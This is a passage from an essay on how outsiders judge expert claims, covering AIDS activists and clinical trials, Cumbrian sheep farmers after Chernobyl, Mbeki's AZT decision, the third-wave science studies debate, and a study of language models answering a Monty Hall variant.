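The activists had a better case about entry criteria. Protocols often excluded people whose laboratory results fell outside a set range or who had already taken certain drugs, because researchers wanted similar patients and "clean" data. Harrington cited a worthwhile trial that was recruiting at a "snail's pace" because patients had to test positive for a hard-to-detect sign of active virus. Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, was going blind from an infection and could not join a drug trial for it because he had already tried another drug. He said that his room-mate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a later trial, which researchers could not have learned from their own protocol.

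They also asked why participants had to give up other medicines. One patient believed that AZT, the first approved drug against HIV, was controlling his dementia, but a trial of a drug that might save his sight required him to stop taking AZT. With support from Rebecca Smith of ACT UP, he asked his doctor whether there was any medical reason not to take both drugs and whether anyone had studied them together. He eventually joined a new study that alternated the two. A patient needs to know little biology to ask either question, and would learn something if the doctor could not give a reason.

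The statistician David Byar agreed with the activists that trial participants could take other medicines. Random assignment should put about the same proportion of people taking another medicine in each group, so that medicine should not favour either group. Byar also argued against excluding people with abnormal laboratory results, since doctors would eventually prescribe the trial drug to such people and needed to know whether they could tolerate it.

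Experts were already arguing about which patients trials should include before the activists arrived. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein of Yale distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use similar patients to get a clean answer, from "pragmatic" ones, which include the range of patients doctors treat. The distinction reached the activists through a book on research ethics and then through *AIDS Treatment News*, a newsletter edited by John James, a former computer programmer. Susan Ellenberg, a biostatistician who had worked on the federal trials, recalled that activists and statisticians agreed immediately, but for different reasons. The activists were angry that people couldn't get into trials, while the statisticians feared that the results wouldn't apply to anybody.

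The activists also complained that the trials left out certain groups. In 1989 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that black and Latino people made up 42% of adult American AIDS patients but only 20% of participants in the main federal trials. Injection drug users made up 28% of cases and 11% of participants.

Researchers then broadened their entry criteria, recruited more varied participants and let them take other medicines. Many of these practices were already common in cancer trials. Activists also became full voting members of the committees that oversaw AIDS drug development at the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

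It is hard to say how much of this the activists achieved through their knowledge. Demonstrations at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1988 and the NIH in 1990 each drew more than 1,000 people. Researchers also needed patients to join trials and follow the rules, and the activists could influence whether they did. Epstein thinks this pressure mattered, but that researchers also felt bound to consider the activists' arguments once the activists could make them in technical language. Byar's support is better evidence that the activists were right than their committee seats are, because he could check the statistics himself.

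### Concorde and the split among activists

In 1989 Martin Delaney of Project Inform ran his own trial of Compound Q, a drug from a Chinese cucumber. The drug had killed infected cells in the test tube. The trial had 42 participants in three cities and no placebo group, and some participants also took other medicines. Two participants went into comas. Delaney defended the study as a "real-world laboratory", but admitted in 1990 that getting answers took a lot longer than he had thought.

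AZT divided the activists more seriously. American guidelines recommended it for people with fewer than 500 CD4 cells (immune cells that HIV destroys) per cubic millimetre of blood, even if they had no symptoms. In the Concorde trial, British and French researchers gave AZT immediately to 877 people without symptoms and gave another 872 a placebo until they became ill. The researchers reported in April 1993 that the people treated immediately had more CD4 cells on average but did not live longer. After three years, 92% of them were alive, compared with 93% of the others.

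Project Inform and *AIDS Treatment News*, which had favoured early treatment, looked for faults in the trial and found some real ones. The dose was twice what doctors were prescribing by 1993. The researchers had also changed the protocol partway through so that people with fewer than 500 CD4 cells could start AZT openly. Of the 872 people in the placebo group, 282 had done so before they became ill, but the researchers still counted them as untreated. This is standard practice, called *intention to treat*, because people who switch may differ from those who don't, and moving them would bias the randomised comparison. But researchers can miss a real benefit if a third of the untreated group is taking the drug.

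In New York, where activists had been less keen on AZT, the newsletter *Treatment Issues* complained that American officials were playing the result down because they had so much invested in the drug. A patient who read both newsletters would have found competent arguments in each, mostly supporting what its writers already thought. The main finding held up, however. Researchers followed the participants in the American trial that had first suggested a benefit from early AZT, and they also found that the benefit faded and that early treatment did not improve survival.

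A few months later, at a conference in Berlin, activists found a flaw in a specialist's analysis. Margaret Fischl had compared AZT, a similar drug called ddC, and the two combined. The disease had progressed or the patient had died in 42%, 43% and 39% of cases respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fischl emphasised a subgroup with higher CD4 counts in which the combination seemed to help. Members of the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which had split off from ACT UP in New York, objected that she was searching the data for a positive result. If researchers divide patients into enough subgroups, a useless drug will probably appear to work in one of them by chance. Harrington added that this subgroup had also had the fewest deaths and serious illnesses, and so provided the weakest evidence.

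Ellenberg told Epstein that the activists had become "very methodologically astute". But the objection did not settle the matter, because the researchers said they had chosen the subgroups in June 1992, before anyone looked at the main results. Specialists also disagreed about how to analyse the trial. Some clinicians wanted to stop counting patients soon after they gave up the drugs, which made the combination look better, but biostatisticians said this would introduce bias.

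By 1994 TAG wanted stronger evidence before the FDA approved new drugs, and proposed trials with as many as 5,000 people. It warned that fast approval might encourage companies to produce more mediocre drugs resembling AZT. Activists in San Francisco, who answered calls from patients wanting drugs immediately, thought TAG had lost touch with them. One said activists could reach a point where they "start trying to think like a scientist". TAG's members, many of whom had HIV, rejected this criticism and said they wanted both access and answers.

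When TAG's leaders turned to laboratory research in 1992, Harrington and Gregg Gonsalves wrote that activists based their claim to expertise in trials on lived experience, and that most of them could not do the same for basic biology. Some spent time in Fauci's laboratory and helped researchers by telling them what others were working on, much as Collins had done among the physicists.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

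The sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, knew a great deal before any scientist arrived. In May 1986 thunderstorms deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the fells, the high open hills where their sheep graze. Scientists and politicians said the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and scientists confidently said the ban would last about three weeks. After three weeks the government extended it indefinitely. The ban covered about 500 Cumbrian farms at first and 150 within three months. Those 150 were still under restrictions when the sociologist Brian Wynne published *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), an analysis of long interviews with the farmers.

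The forecast failed because the scientists used a model based on clay soils. Clay binds caesium, so plants cannot take it up. The scientists expected the sheep to eat contaminated grass once, after which the caesium would stay in the ground. But the fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. Roots took it up again, and the sheep went on eating it. The scientists worked this out over the next two years, as the levels stayed high.

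Nothing in Wynne's account suggests that the farmers knew about the chemistry either. Some ecologists told him afterwards that they had known and had told the government, but officials ignored them. If so, this mistake came from consulting the wrong scientists, and more attention to the farmers might not have prevented it.

The farmers did know about sheep and grass. To test whether spreading the mineral bentonite on the ground would bind the caesium, scientists fenced sheep into plots that had received different amounts. The farmers said that sheep used to roaming open fells would lose condition in pens, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, but later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

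Scientists also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures while the lambs' caesium levels fell. But valley grass is so scarce that farmers have to sell their lambs in late summer and autumn. One said the valley would be "reduced to a desert in days", and keeping the lambs would also harm the next year's crop. Another heard an official mention straw as feed, but had never known a sheep to eat it. When farmers followed advice to keep their lambs, the caesium levels stayed high, and some farmers lost compensation because they had not sold in time.

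### Why the farmers distrusted the scientists

The failed forecasts gave the farmers good reason to doubt later ones, particularly since the scientists did not admit the mistake. Farmers also saw how officials produced their measurements. To test a live sheep, an official held a counter against its backside, though sheep jump about. One farmer watched 13 or 14 sheep fail, but only three failed when the official measured them again. He could see without knowing any physics that the readings were less certain than the public statements.

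It was harder to establish where the caesium had come from. The Sellafield nuclear plant stood close to the most contaminated area. In 1957, when the plant was called Windscale, a reactor there had burned for days and spread caesium over much of the same land. Scientists said they could tell the sources apart by comparing two forms of caesium. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old material contains relatively little of it. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about ten to one in typical Sellafield material and about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl. At public meetings, the scientists presented this as clear proof that Chernobyl was to blame.

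Many farmers didn't believe the scientists' claim that the contamination came from Chernobyl. When Wynne's interviewers asked why, the farmers often talked about the secrecy that had surrounded the 1957 fire. Some said that the worst contamination lay where steam from Sellafield's cooling towers hit the hills. Scientists later acknowledged that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. So the farmers were right that the scientists had overstated their case, but those who thought that none of the caesium came from Chernobyl were wrong.

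The farmers also asked to see measurements of caesium on the fells from before 1986, which would show whether the contamination was new. The Ministry of Agriculture first referred them to a document containing only later data, and then to earlier data from the lowland coast. A non-expert can see that neither set of data shows caesium levels on the fells before 1986. The farmers concluded that the ministry either was hiding the measurements or had never taken any, but they could not tell which.

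Wynne lists seven criteria by which laypeople judge science, including whether its predictions work, whether scientists accept criticism and take account of other people's knowledge, and whom they work for. Most of these provide evidence about the scientists rather than about caesium. Laypeople can use them to show that a group of scientists is overconfident, but not to make a better estimate. The evidence also does not show how well the farmers could tell the ministry's correct claims from its incorrect ones, since someone who disbelieved everything the ministry said would have been right about the three-week forecast too.

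Wynne thinks the farmers also distrusted the scientists because they felt that having their skills ignored threatened their identity as a specialist community. Although the forecasts and the abandoned experiment would have given anybody grounds for doubt, he found that the farmers rarely voiced their suspicions of Sellafield in public, partly because relatives and neighbours worked there.

### Whether they were non-experts

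Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, object to the phrase "lay expertise", which Epstein had used in his title. They argue that a layperson is by definition not an expert, and that the phrase suggests anyone could be an expert. They prefer "experience-based experts" for people with specialist skills but no certificate, and stress that such people belong to small groups. In Cumbria, the government's radiation scientists were certified experts and the hill farmers were uncertified experts. A local shopkeeper who had never kept sheep would be a layperson, even if she was very worried about the fallout.

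Collins and Evans therefore count the farmers as contributory experts. They are plainly right about hill farming, but that doesn't make the farmers experts on caesium. These examples from Epstein and Wynne show that whether someone is an expert depends on the question.

| Question | Who had relevant experience | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will fell sheep stay in condition in pens? | Farmers | Scientists penned them, then abandoned the experiment |
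| How long will caesium keep getting into grass on peat? | Some ecologists | Officials forecast three weeks, but restrictions lasted for years |
| How much of the caesium came from Chernobyl? | Radiation scientists | They first blamed Chernobyl, then put its share at about half |
| Will patients obey a protocol that bars their other medicines? | Patients and activists | Activists reported that some patients lied or broke the rules |
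| Do other medicines bias a randomised trial? | Statisticians | Byar said that they need not |

On the first and fourth questions, the supposed non-experts knew more than the scientists. The farmers and patients were using their own knowledge, so these are not examples of laypeople assessing an expert's claim from outside.

The activists are harder to classify. Collins and Evans say that the activists acquired interactional expertise in clinical trials, but some activists also helped to redesign trials, which is a contribution to the field. Unlike the farmers, the activists began as non-experts, so their case shows that outsiders can learn to assess some technical claims within a few years if they have enough help.

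It is less clear how Lein learned. She began with a pile of papers, and Collins and Evans would not expect reading alone to be enough. She also joined a group that met to discuss those papers, so her case fits their view, but it does not show how much the discussions added.

Both cases may also be unusually favourable to outsiders. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* notes that researchers came to favour cases in which local knowledge seemed better than expert accounts. Sociologists have less reason to spend years studying a community that was mistaken.

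### The third wave and its critics

Collins and Evans were addressing a dilemma for democracies. If officials put technical decisions to the widest possible public, they may never reach one, but if they leave decisions to experts, the public may refuse to accept them. Collins and Evans describe three waves of thinking about this, which they admit are caricatures. In the first, during the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists mostly took the authority of science for granted. In the second, from the early 1970s, sociologists showed that experiments and theories alone do not end scientific disputes and that social factors help to end them, so scientists could no longer claim the right to decide on the grounds that they had special access to the truth.

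Collins and Evans accept this, but think it left sociologists unable to say why anyone should value a scientist's advice more than a neighbour's. They call this the *problem of extension*. Once officials involve people without formal qualifications, they need a reason not to involve everybody. Collins and Evans propose a third wave that treats expertise as real and acquired through experience, and limits involvement to people who have it. This can mean more public involvement than before or less.

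Critics replied that nobody can draw this line while a dispute is going on, because each side denies that the other's experts are experts, and observers find out who was right only afterwards. Arie Rip, in *Constructing Expertise* (2003), also stressed that people create expertise partly by claiming it and having others accept the claim. Collins and Evans had already answered that politicians have to choose advisers before scientists agree, so refusing to help them choose does not avoid the problem. This seems right, although a sociologist who tries to help may have to judge specialists in a field he doesn't know.

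In his reply, *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003), Wynne complained instead that Collins and Evans took the question for granted and asked only who was qualified to answer it. In his view, people in public disputes are often arguing about what the question should be, and experts have no special right to settle that. In his Cumbrian study, for example, officials wanted to know when caesium levels would fall below the limit. The farmers also wanted to know why nobody seemed to have measured the fells before 1986, and who would pay if the forecasts were wrong.

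Sheila Jasanoff, in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), agreed that experts should not set the question alone, and also argued for accountability. Experts get their authority from institutions such as courts and regulators, which differ from country to country, and the public needs to be able to challenge how those institutions use that authority. On this view, people may take part in a decision because it affects them and officials act in their name, even if they have no special knowledge.

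Collins and Evans answered their critics in *King Canute Meets the Beach Boys* (2003). They accepted that the public has a political right to help frame the question, but said that some questions still have technical answers and that somebody has to decide whose answers to use. Their critics had said little about how to make that decision.

The two sides disagree less than the tone of the exchange suggests, because they are mostly discussing different things. The farmers deserved a hearing on whether penned sheep lose condition, which is a matter of knowledge, because they knew about it. They would have deserved a hearing on whether the government should compensate farmers for bad advice even if they had known nothing about sheep, because that is a matter of legitimacy. Rip's point is partly about knowledge, because it concerns whether anyone can identify experts during a dispute. Wynne's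 and Jasanoff's points about framing are mainly about legitimacy, but they affect knowledge too, because a correct answer to the wrong question can mislead people. Collins and Evans offer more help to a non-expert who wants to know whether a claim is true, though they cannot tell her whether she is asking about the right claim.

The dispute resumed in 2017, when many people were worried about "post-truth" politics. In *STS as Science or Politics?*, Collins, Evans and Martin Weinel argued that sociologists who treated all knowledge claims alike had invited the kind of scepticism about experts then common in politics. In *No Funeral Bells*, Jasanoff and Hilton Simmet argued that disputes over public facts are also disputes over values, so restoring experts' authority would not end them.

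### A lay panel that writes the questions

The Danish Board of Technology developed the *consensus conference* in the late 1980s as a way to let laypeople frame the question. A panel of about 15 citizens with no special knowledge of a technology spends two weekends reading about it and writing questions. Experts then answer these in public over several days, the panel questions them further, and its members write a report they can all accept. The experts may correct factual errors in the report but may not change its conclusions. David Guston evaluated the first American version, a 1997 panel on telecommunications and democracy, by interviewing participants in 1999. He found that it had little effect on policy and more on what the participants learned. But people can learn many facts from experts without getting better at telling when an expert is wrong. To measure that ability, an evaluator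 would have to include some unsound answers among those the panel hears.

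## President Mbeki and the drug AZT: judging experts without contact with them

In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, the new president of South Africa, was weighing sound and unsound expert claims about AZT, reading nearly all of them in print. Doctors and activists wanted public hospitals to offer the drug to pregnant women with HIV, who can pass the virus to their babies. On 28 October he told the National Council of Provinces, a house of parliament, that a large volume of scientific literature described AZT as toxic enough to be "a danger to health". He had asked his health minister to investigate, and he urged members to read the literature on the internet for themselves. He also said legal cases over the drug were pending in South Africa, Britain and the United States.

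*Thabo Mbeki, HIV/AIDS and bogus scientific controversies* (Weinel, 2009) reports that the claim about legal cases was apparently wrong. In Goldman's terms it was exoteric, and a government lawyer could probably have checked it in a few days. The claim about toxicity was harder to check, and partly true. AZT can damage the blood, muscles and liver, especially in people who take it for years, and the manufacturer warned doctors about this. But a pregnant woman would take it for only weeks or months, and it could greatly reduce her baby's risk of catching HIV. In the trial that established the treatment, reported by Edward Connor and colleagues in 1994, about 8% of babies caught HIV when they and their mothers received AZT, compared with about 25% with a placebo.

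By 1999 specialists hardly disagreed about using AZT to protect babies. A search of medical databases such as PubMed turns up only one peer-reviewed paper from the 1990s in which researchers thought the drug's risks outweighed its benefits, and scientists who reviewed its safety in 2000 ignored that paper. In hundreds of other papers, researchers discussed the risks but concluded that the benefits were greater when the drug was used to protect babies.

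### What Mbeki had read

Weinel's doctoral thesis, *Technological Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2010), reconstructs how Mbeki reached his view of AZT. Mbeki had a master's degree in economics and no training in medicine or natural science. In the spring of 1999 he read an exchange between Anthony Brink, a barrister who had taught himself about AZT, and Desmond Martin, who headed a society of HIV doctors. Brink thought the drug was too toxic to count as a medicine. Martin replied that its side effects were not severe and that the risk was worth taking.

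By August Mbeki also had a set of papers by Peter Duesberg, an American scientist who believed that toxic drugs, including AZT, caused AIDS and that HIV did not. A few days before the speech, somebody sent him a long review by Eleni Papadopulos-Eleopulos and her colleagues in Perth, Australia, who argued that AZT was useless and highly toxic. He had also downloaded material from many websites, including the World Health Organization's.

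Mbeki summoned a few South African HIV scientists and asked them to assess Duesberg's papers. A scientist who knew about the meeting told Weinel that the contact ended quickly, once Mbeki realised how critical the scientists were of what he had been reading. Weinel found no evidence that Mbeki had talked to Duesberg or the Perth group before the speech.

According to a history published by the South African Medical Research Council (SAMRC), Mbeki had championed Virodene, a supposed AIDS drug that the council's president dismissed as "nonsense". So he did not doubt all medical claims, since he trusted this unsound one while doubting a sound one. Two claims are far too few to measure his sensitivity, but he misjudged both, and random guessing would have been right about one on average.

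### The delay and its cost

After the speech, South Africa's drug regulator reviewed AZT and by February 2000 had found no serious disagreement among experts. The government did not accept this. In May Mbeki convened an advisory panel of 33 people, about half of whom denied that HIV causes AIDS or that drugs like AZT helped. A South African scientist told Weinel that the 16 or so dissidents on the panel were nearly all there were, while the mainstream members were a small sample from around the world. The panel would have made the field seem evenly divided to anyone listening.

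In August 2000 the government agreed to test another drug, nevirapine, at 18 sites. It then resisted a national programme until it lost its last appeal in the Constitutional Court in July 2002. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the government's delays led to about 35,000 avoidable infections in babies between 2000 and 2005. They put the total loss at more than 330,000 lives, counting adults who went without treatment.

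These estimates depend on how fast the government could have supplied the drugs, and they cover its whole policy. Mbeki's misreading of the science accounts for only part of the delay, because the government also said throughout that it could not afford the treatment. In his thesis, Weinel examines the 22 months before August 2000 and attributes about six of them to the government's misrepresentation of expert advice on safety. He thinks the larger problem was political, because hardly anyone could overrule Mbeki and a few people around him.

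### Six questions for an expert source

The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997), proposed six critical questions for anyone who relies on an expert. They concern the person's expertise, the field it belongs to, what exactly the person asserted, their trustworthiness, whether other experts agree, and what evidence the assertion is based on. Mbeki could have put all six questions to his sources.

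Duesberg did very well on expertise. He was a professor at Berkeley and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, and a scientist Weinel interviewed called him a "giant of retrovirology". Brink was a lawyer, but most of his evidence consisted of quotations from scientists.

The question about field is harder for an outsider, who may not realise how far apart two subjects are. Duesberg knew about the family of viruses to which HIV belongs, but Mbeki needed to know whether a drug was safe in pregnancy. The Perth review's main authors had done no substantial research on HIV, which an assistant could perhaps have discovered by looking up their publications.

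Mbeki might have learned most by asking what the experts had actually asserted. Brink, a barrister, defends the president in *Martin Weinel's critique of Mbeki* with quotations from well-known researchers about how toxic AZT is. He is not a reliable guide to the drug, because he denies, contrary to the trial evidence, that it protects babies, but his article gives a good idea of how the case looked to a reader. Several of the quotations concern adults on long-term treatment. One researcher asks why people who are well should take AZT, and another passage is about the Concorde trial. A careful reader with no medical training could notice that neither deals with a short course in pregnancy. Collins says in *Rejecting knowledge claims* that long-term treatment was the only use of these drugs that had ever been controversial. But this check would not have answered every objection, because Brink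 also quotes the scientist Richard Beltz, whom he calls the drug's inventor, warning against giving AZT to pregnant women.

Asking who was trustworthy might have made matters worse. The dissidents were committed to an unpopular theory, but the other side had interests too. The Mail & Guardian reported that Glaxo Wellcome, which made AZT, responded to the speech by calling Mbeki "misinformed". Brink also quotes South African specialists who described the drug as harmless. Anyone who had read the manufacturer's own warning would have known they were exaggerating, and might have trusted them less on everything else.

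The dissenting papers clearly fail the test of agreement with other experts. An outsider could find this out without knowing any pharmacology, by asking a number of specialists or by noticing that regulators in several countries had approved AZT. But someone who reads only dissenting papers will find that they agree with one another.

The Perth review appeared in a journal with little influence and a history of publishing fringe research, and it cited hardly anything from the middle or late 1990s. It still looked impressive, and Mbeki described it to a newspaper as "a lengthy article with millions of references" in a "very senior scientific journal". Any reader could check the dates in the list of references, but would need to know how much the field had changed to see why they mattered.

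Mbeki could therefore have worked through the whole list and found only one clear failure. A reader can explain that failure away by supposing, as Brink does, that the majority are protecting their careers.

### Four grades of social judgment

Collins and Weinel trust such lists less, because people need to know a field to judge how much a credential or track record is worth in it. They think it matters more how close the person judging is to the experts, so they divide transmuted expertise into four grades.

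*Ubiquitous discrimination* uses the social knowledge that people acquire by living in a society. Collins and Weinel's best example is the Moon landings. When they ask physical scientists why they believe in the landings, the scientists tend to give technical answers, such as how high the astronauts bounced, but NASA could have faked such evidence on film. A better reason is that too many people would have had to keep the secret, and the Soviet Union would have exposed a fake if it had suspected one.

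The second example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen in a simple apparatus at room temperature. By the end of the 1990s, anyone who followed the news could tell that scientists had tried it and given up. To reach this conclusion, people had to disregard the credentials of Martin Fleischmann, a distinguished chemist and co-founder of the field, who still believed in it. If they had asked only Walton's question about expertise, they would have been misled.

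The scare over the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, is a less convincing example. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested that the vaccine might cause autism. He had slight evidence linking autism to measles virus in the gut but none about the combined vaccine, and he continued to recommend separate measles injections. Collins and Weinel say the public could have seen that the claim had no evidence if journalists had not presented the two sides as balanced. But journalists face the same difficulty as their readers. Time (2025) admits in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* that reporters often lack the competence to assess directly what experts tell them.

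Many British parents were wrong about MMR, and some people still believe that the Moon landings were faked. Collins and Weinel warn that ubiquitous discrimination is generally the least reliable grade, but Mbeki had little else to rely on.

*Local discrimination* belongs to people who live or work near the experts, such as the Cumbrian farmers who remembered Sellafield's record. Scientists need *domain-specific discrimination* to judge one another because of what Collins calls the "experimenter's regress". If two teams look for a new effect and only one finds it, the team that found it can say the other did the experiment badly. Scientists usually check whether a difficult experiment was done well by seeing whether it gave the right result, but here nobody agrees what the right result is. So they also consider who is skilful and whom they trust.

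Weinel adds *sociological discrimination*, a kind of judgment made by people who study how science works. In his thesis, he proposes four tests of whether a scientific controversy is genuine: there is an explicit argument among scientists, those making the claim have relevant expertise, they have done the research that a scientific claim requires, and their ideas are continuous with the rest of science. In his earlier article, Weinel defines a genuine controversy as one that the relevant scientists would accept as real. By that standard, the dispute over AZT in pregnancy was not genuine.

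Weinel also says that reading alone cannot give an outsider enough expertise to intervene, because scientists decide in conversation which papers matter. Yet much of the evidence that the AZT controversy was not genuine is in writing. An assistant in Mbeki's office could have counted papers in a database, checked the dates of the references and looked up the journal without meeting a scientist. A person may need some training, though, to think of counting papers. Mbeki's case mostly shows the danger of reading papers that somebody else has selected.

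### Papers that specialists leave unread

Counting works less well when the question is about a single paper. In 1996 Joseph Weber, the physicist who had claimed to detect gravitational waves with metal bars, published a paper connecting his old results with gamma-ray bursts, intense flashes of radiation from space. If other physicists had accepted it, he might have won a Nobel Prize. Collins, who had read the paper, asked a large sample of gravitational-wave physicists what they thought of it and found that none of them had read it. Most of them had stopped believing Weber's claims by about 1975, but an outsider could not have learned that from the paper.

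In 2010 a physicist whom Collins calls "John Clapham" sent him a paper, which Collins used to study such decisions more closely. Clapham, who worked in the physics department of an established university, argued that detectors such as LIGO could never work, because their light travels through a vacuum and the effect would appear only in certain materials. Collins emailed the paper to a dozen gravitational-wave physicists and asked what they would do with it. Ten replied, and none intended to study it further, though one called it professionally done and said the author knew how to write a scientific paper.

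Collins combined their answers with his own knowledge of the field to produce eight reasons for rejecting the paper. He then considered whether he could have used each reason himself.

| Reason for ignoring the paper | Could an outsider use it? |
|---|---|
| Training had directed physicists' attention elsewhere | No |
| Something about the style was wrong | No |
| They had never heard of the journal | Only by knowing which journals a physicist ought to have heard of |
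| They had never heard of the author | Only by knowing which authors a physicist ought to have heard of |
| They had never come across this paper or similar ones by him | Only by knowing what physicists normally come across |
| He had achieved little in science | Only by knowing what counts as a good record |
| The paper and journal drew on a small circle of authors and citations | Perhaps, though it is hard to say how small is too small |
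| Attacks on relativity were long past their "sell-by date" | Collins could, but most outsiders could not |

Even training in a neighbouring field may not be enough. An experienced physicist from another specialty searched for Clapham online and told Collins that he saw "no obvious red flags". But some of the specialists also used the web, and one noticed on the journal's website that the same few authors kept appearing. Another looked Clapham up and found nothing from the past decade in a journal he had much confidence in. A patient outsider could find the same things, and perhaps the editor's open letter complaining about censorship by the scientific establishment, but might not know what to make of them.

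Collins says that none of this proves Clapham wrong, and one of the physicists volunteered that they risked missing "an unknown Einstein". The study is also limited because Collins sent the physicists only one paper, which he expected them to reject. He did not send a sound paper by an unknown author in an obscure journal for comparison, so the study shows how specialists dismiss a paper but not how well they separate good papers from bad ones.

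### Language models as readers

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, apply the argument about reading to language models. They argue that physicists learn what to ignore mostly by talking in small groups, and that models, which learn from text, have no access to that talk. Collins (2024) had already argued, in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, that learning from the internet is not the same as growing up in a society. On this view, a language model is in a similar position to Mbeki when he read about AZT online, although it has read much more than he had.

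Reading much more could make a large difference, since the literature on AZT in pregnancy was so one-sided. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" criteria like the physicists' from written sources alone, because authors so rarely discuss fringe ideas. But they object that such statistics would also count against every radical new idea. This objection is serious if the model is supposed to help run a physics department, but less serious if a president wants to know what most specialists think today.

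Collins and Thorne do not report giving Clapham's paper to any models, though that was the obvious experiment. They asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every answer was no. Then, in late April 2025, they tried a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat, and the contestant can double the chance of winning the car by switching to the remaining box. In the new version, the players have survived an apocalypse, so they might prefer a goat.

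All 20 models advised switching, and none considered that the goat might now be worth more. Six were versions of ChatGPT (4o, 4o mini, GPT-4, o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high) and four were versions of Gemini (2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and Deep Research). The others were Claude, Copilot, Cohere, Meta's model, Mistral, Perplexity, two versions of DeepSeek and two of Grok 3. Collins and Thorne kept answers from ten people, all of whom had considered the goat's value. But they discarded four other answers, two because the person gave no explanation, which makes the difference between people and models look larger than it was. The riddle also tests common sense about goats, which has little to do with recognising a fringe paper.

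These models all date from April 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Collins and Thorne expected later models to solve the riddle within a year or two, once people had discussed it online. If that happens, it will be hard to tell whether the models reason better or have read the answer. Collins also made up a version in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne admit that this result, which fits their theory badly, is a puzzle. A later model passed Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish experiment, which suggests that text can convey more of a group's unwritten habits than Collins and Thorne allow. However, that experiment did not test judgments about scientific papers. Researchers could settle the matter by giving current models a mixture of new fringe papers and new sound ones, and comparing their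 choices with those of specialists.

### When the minority was right

Specialists have sometimes ignored people who were right. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid and stress. Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, and Barry Marshall, a trainee physician there, thought a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* caused them. In 1983 an Australian gastroenterology society rejected Marshall's proposed talk. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the bacterium, and in 2005 Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize.

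Several of the physicists' reasons for ignoring Clapham would have applied to Marshall, who was unknown and had achieved little. He would also have failed Walton's question about whether an expert agrees with other experts. Knowing which hospital he worked at would not have helped an outsider judge him, because Papadopulos-Eleopulos worked at the same one.

Weinel's four tests give a better result. By 1984 Warren and Marshall had grown the bacterium in the laboratory and published their findings in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, and other researchers were looking for it in their own patients. A sociologist applying the tests would probably have called the controversy genuine. But a patient would have learned only that the question was open, and in 1982, before Warren and Marshall had published anything, their claim would probably have failed the tests.

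Thalidomide, another of Brink's examples, is a poor parallel to AZT. Doctors gave this sedative to pregnant women until Widukind Lenz and William McBride warned that it was crippling babies. Nobody had run a proper controlled trial of it in pregnancy, and the German manufacturer withdrew it within about two weeks of Lenz's warning in November 1961. Researchers had tested AZT in pregnant women, however, and its critics had argued their case for years without persuading the people who studied the drug.

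Collins and Weinel accept that majorities are sometimes wrong, but they reply that scientists can wait for the truth, while a government must use the best judgment available when it has to decide. Collins adds a thought experiment in which Clapham has to choose a policy for LIGO without knowing whether he will be himself or one of his critics. Collins thinks even Clapham would agree to leave the project alone.

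The reply works well for AZT, because every month of waiting meant more infected babies, but it is less comforting for ulcers. In 1984 the best available judgment was probably to keep prescribing drugs that reduce acid and to pay for trials of antibiotics. That was sensible, but many patients would still have had inferior treatment for years. Acting on the best current judgment also does not settle how much to spend on finding out whether it is wrong.

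The charge of hindsight is harder to answer. Collins and Weinel wrote about cold fusion, MMR and AZT after most people knew how each dispute had ended, and the majority was right in all three. They can fairly say that most of the evidence they use about AZT was available in 1999. But a person who always sides with the majority, and so has a sensitivity of zero, would also have judged all three cases correctly.

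Weinel's tests seem to do better than this, since they distinguish Marshall's claim from Duesberg's. But anyone who applies them today already knows that Marshall won the Nobel Prize. A fair trial would have people who did not know the outcomes apply the tests to many disputes from a single year, including obscure ones, using only the information available at the time.

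## Jurors who hear experts cross-examined

In 1993 the U.S. Supreme Court relied on cross-examination to protect juries from bad science. The case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, concerned Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that the mothers of Jason Daubert and another child had taken during pregnancy. Both children had serious birth defects, and their families blamed the drug. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013) summarises the evidence. The families' eight experts cited test-tube and animal studies, the drug's chemical resemblance to substances known to cause birth defects, and a pooled analysis of studies of pregnant women. The company's epidemiologist replied that no published study had found a statistically significant link. The lower courts rejected the claim because scientists did not generally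 accept the methods behind it. American courts had used this test of general acceptance since 1923.

The Supreme Court said that general acceptance could no longer be the only test, and that trial judges had to decide for themselves whether scientific evidence was relevant and reliable. They could ask whether the theory was testable, how often the technique gave wrong results, whether other scientists had reviewed the research and whether they accepted it. If a judge admitted shaky evidence, lawyers could attack it with "vigorous cross-examination" and contrary evidence, and the judge could instruct the jury carefully on the burden of proof. The Daubert family's experts never faced a jury, because in 1995 an appeal court again ruled for the company without a trial.

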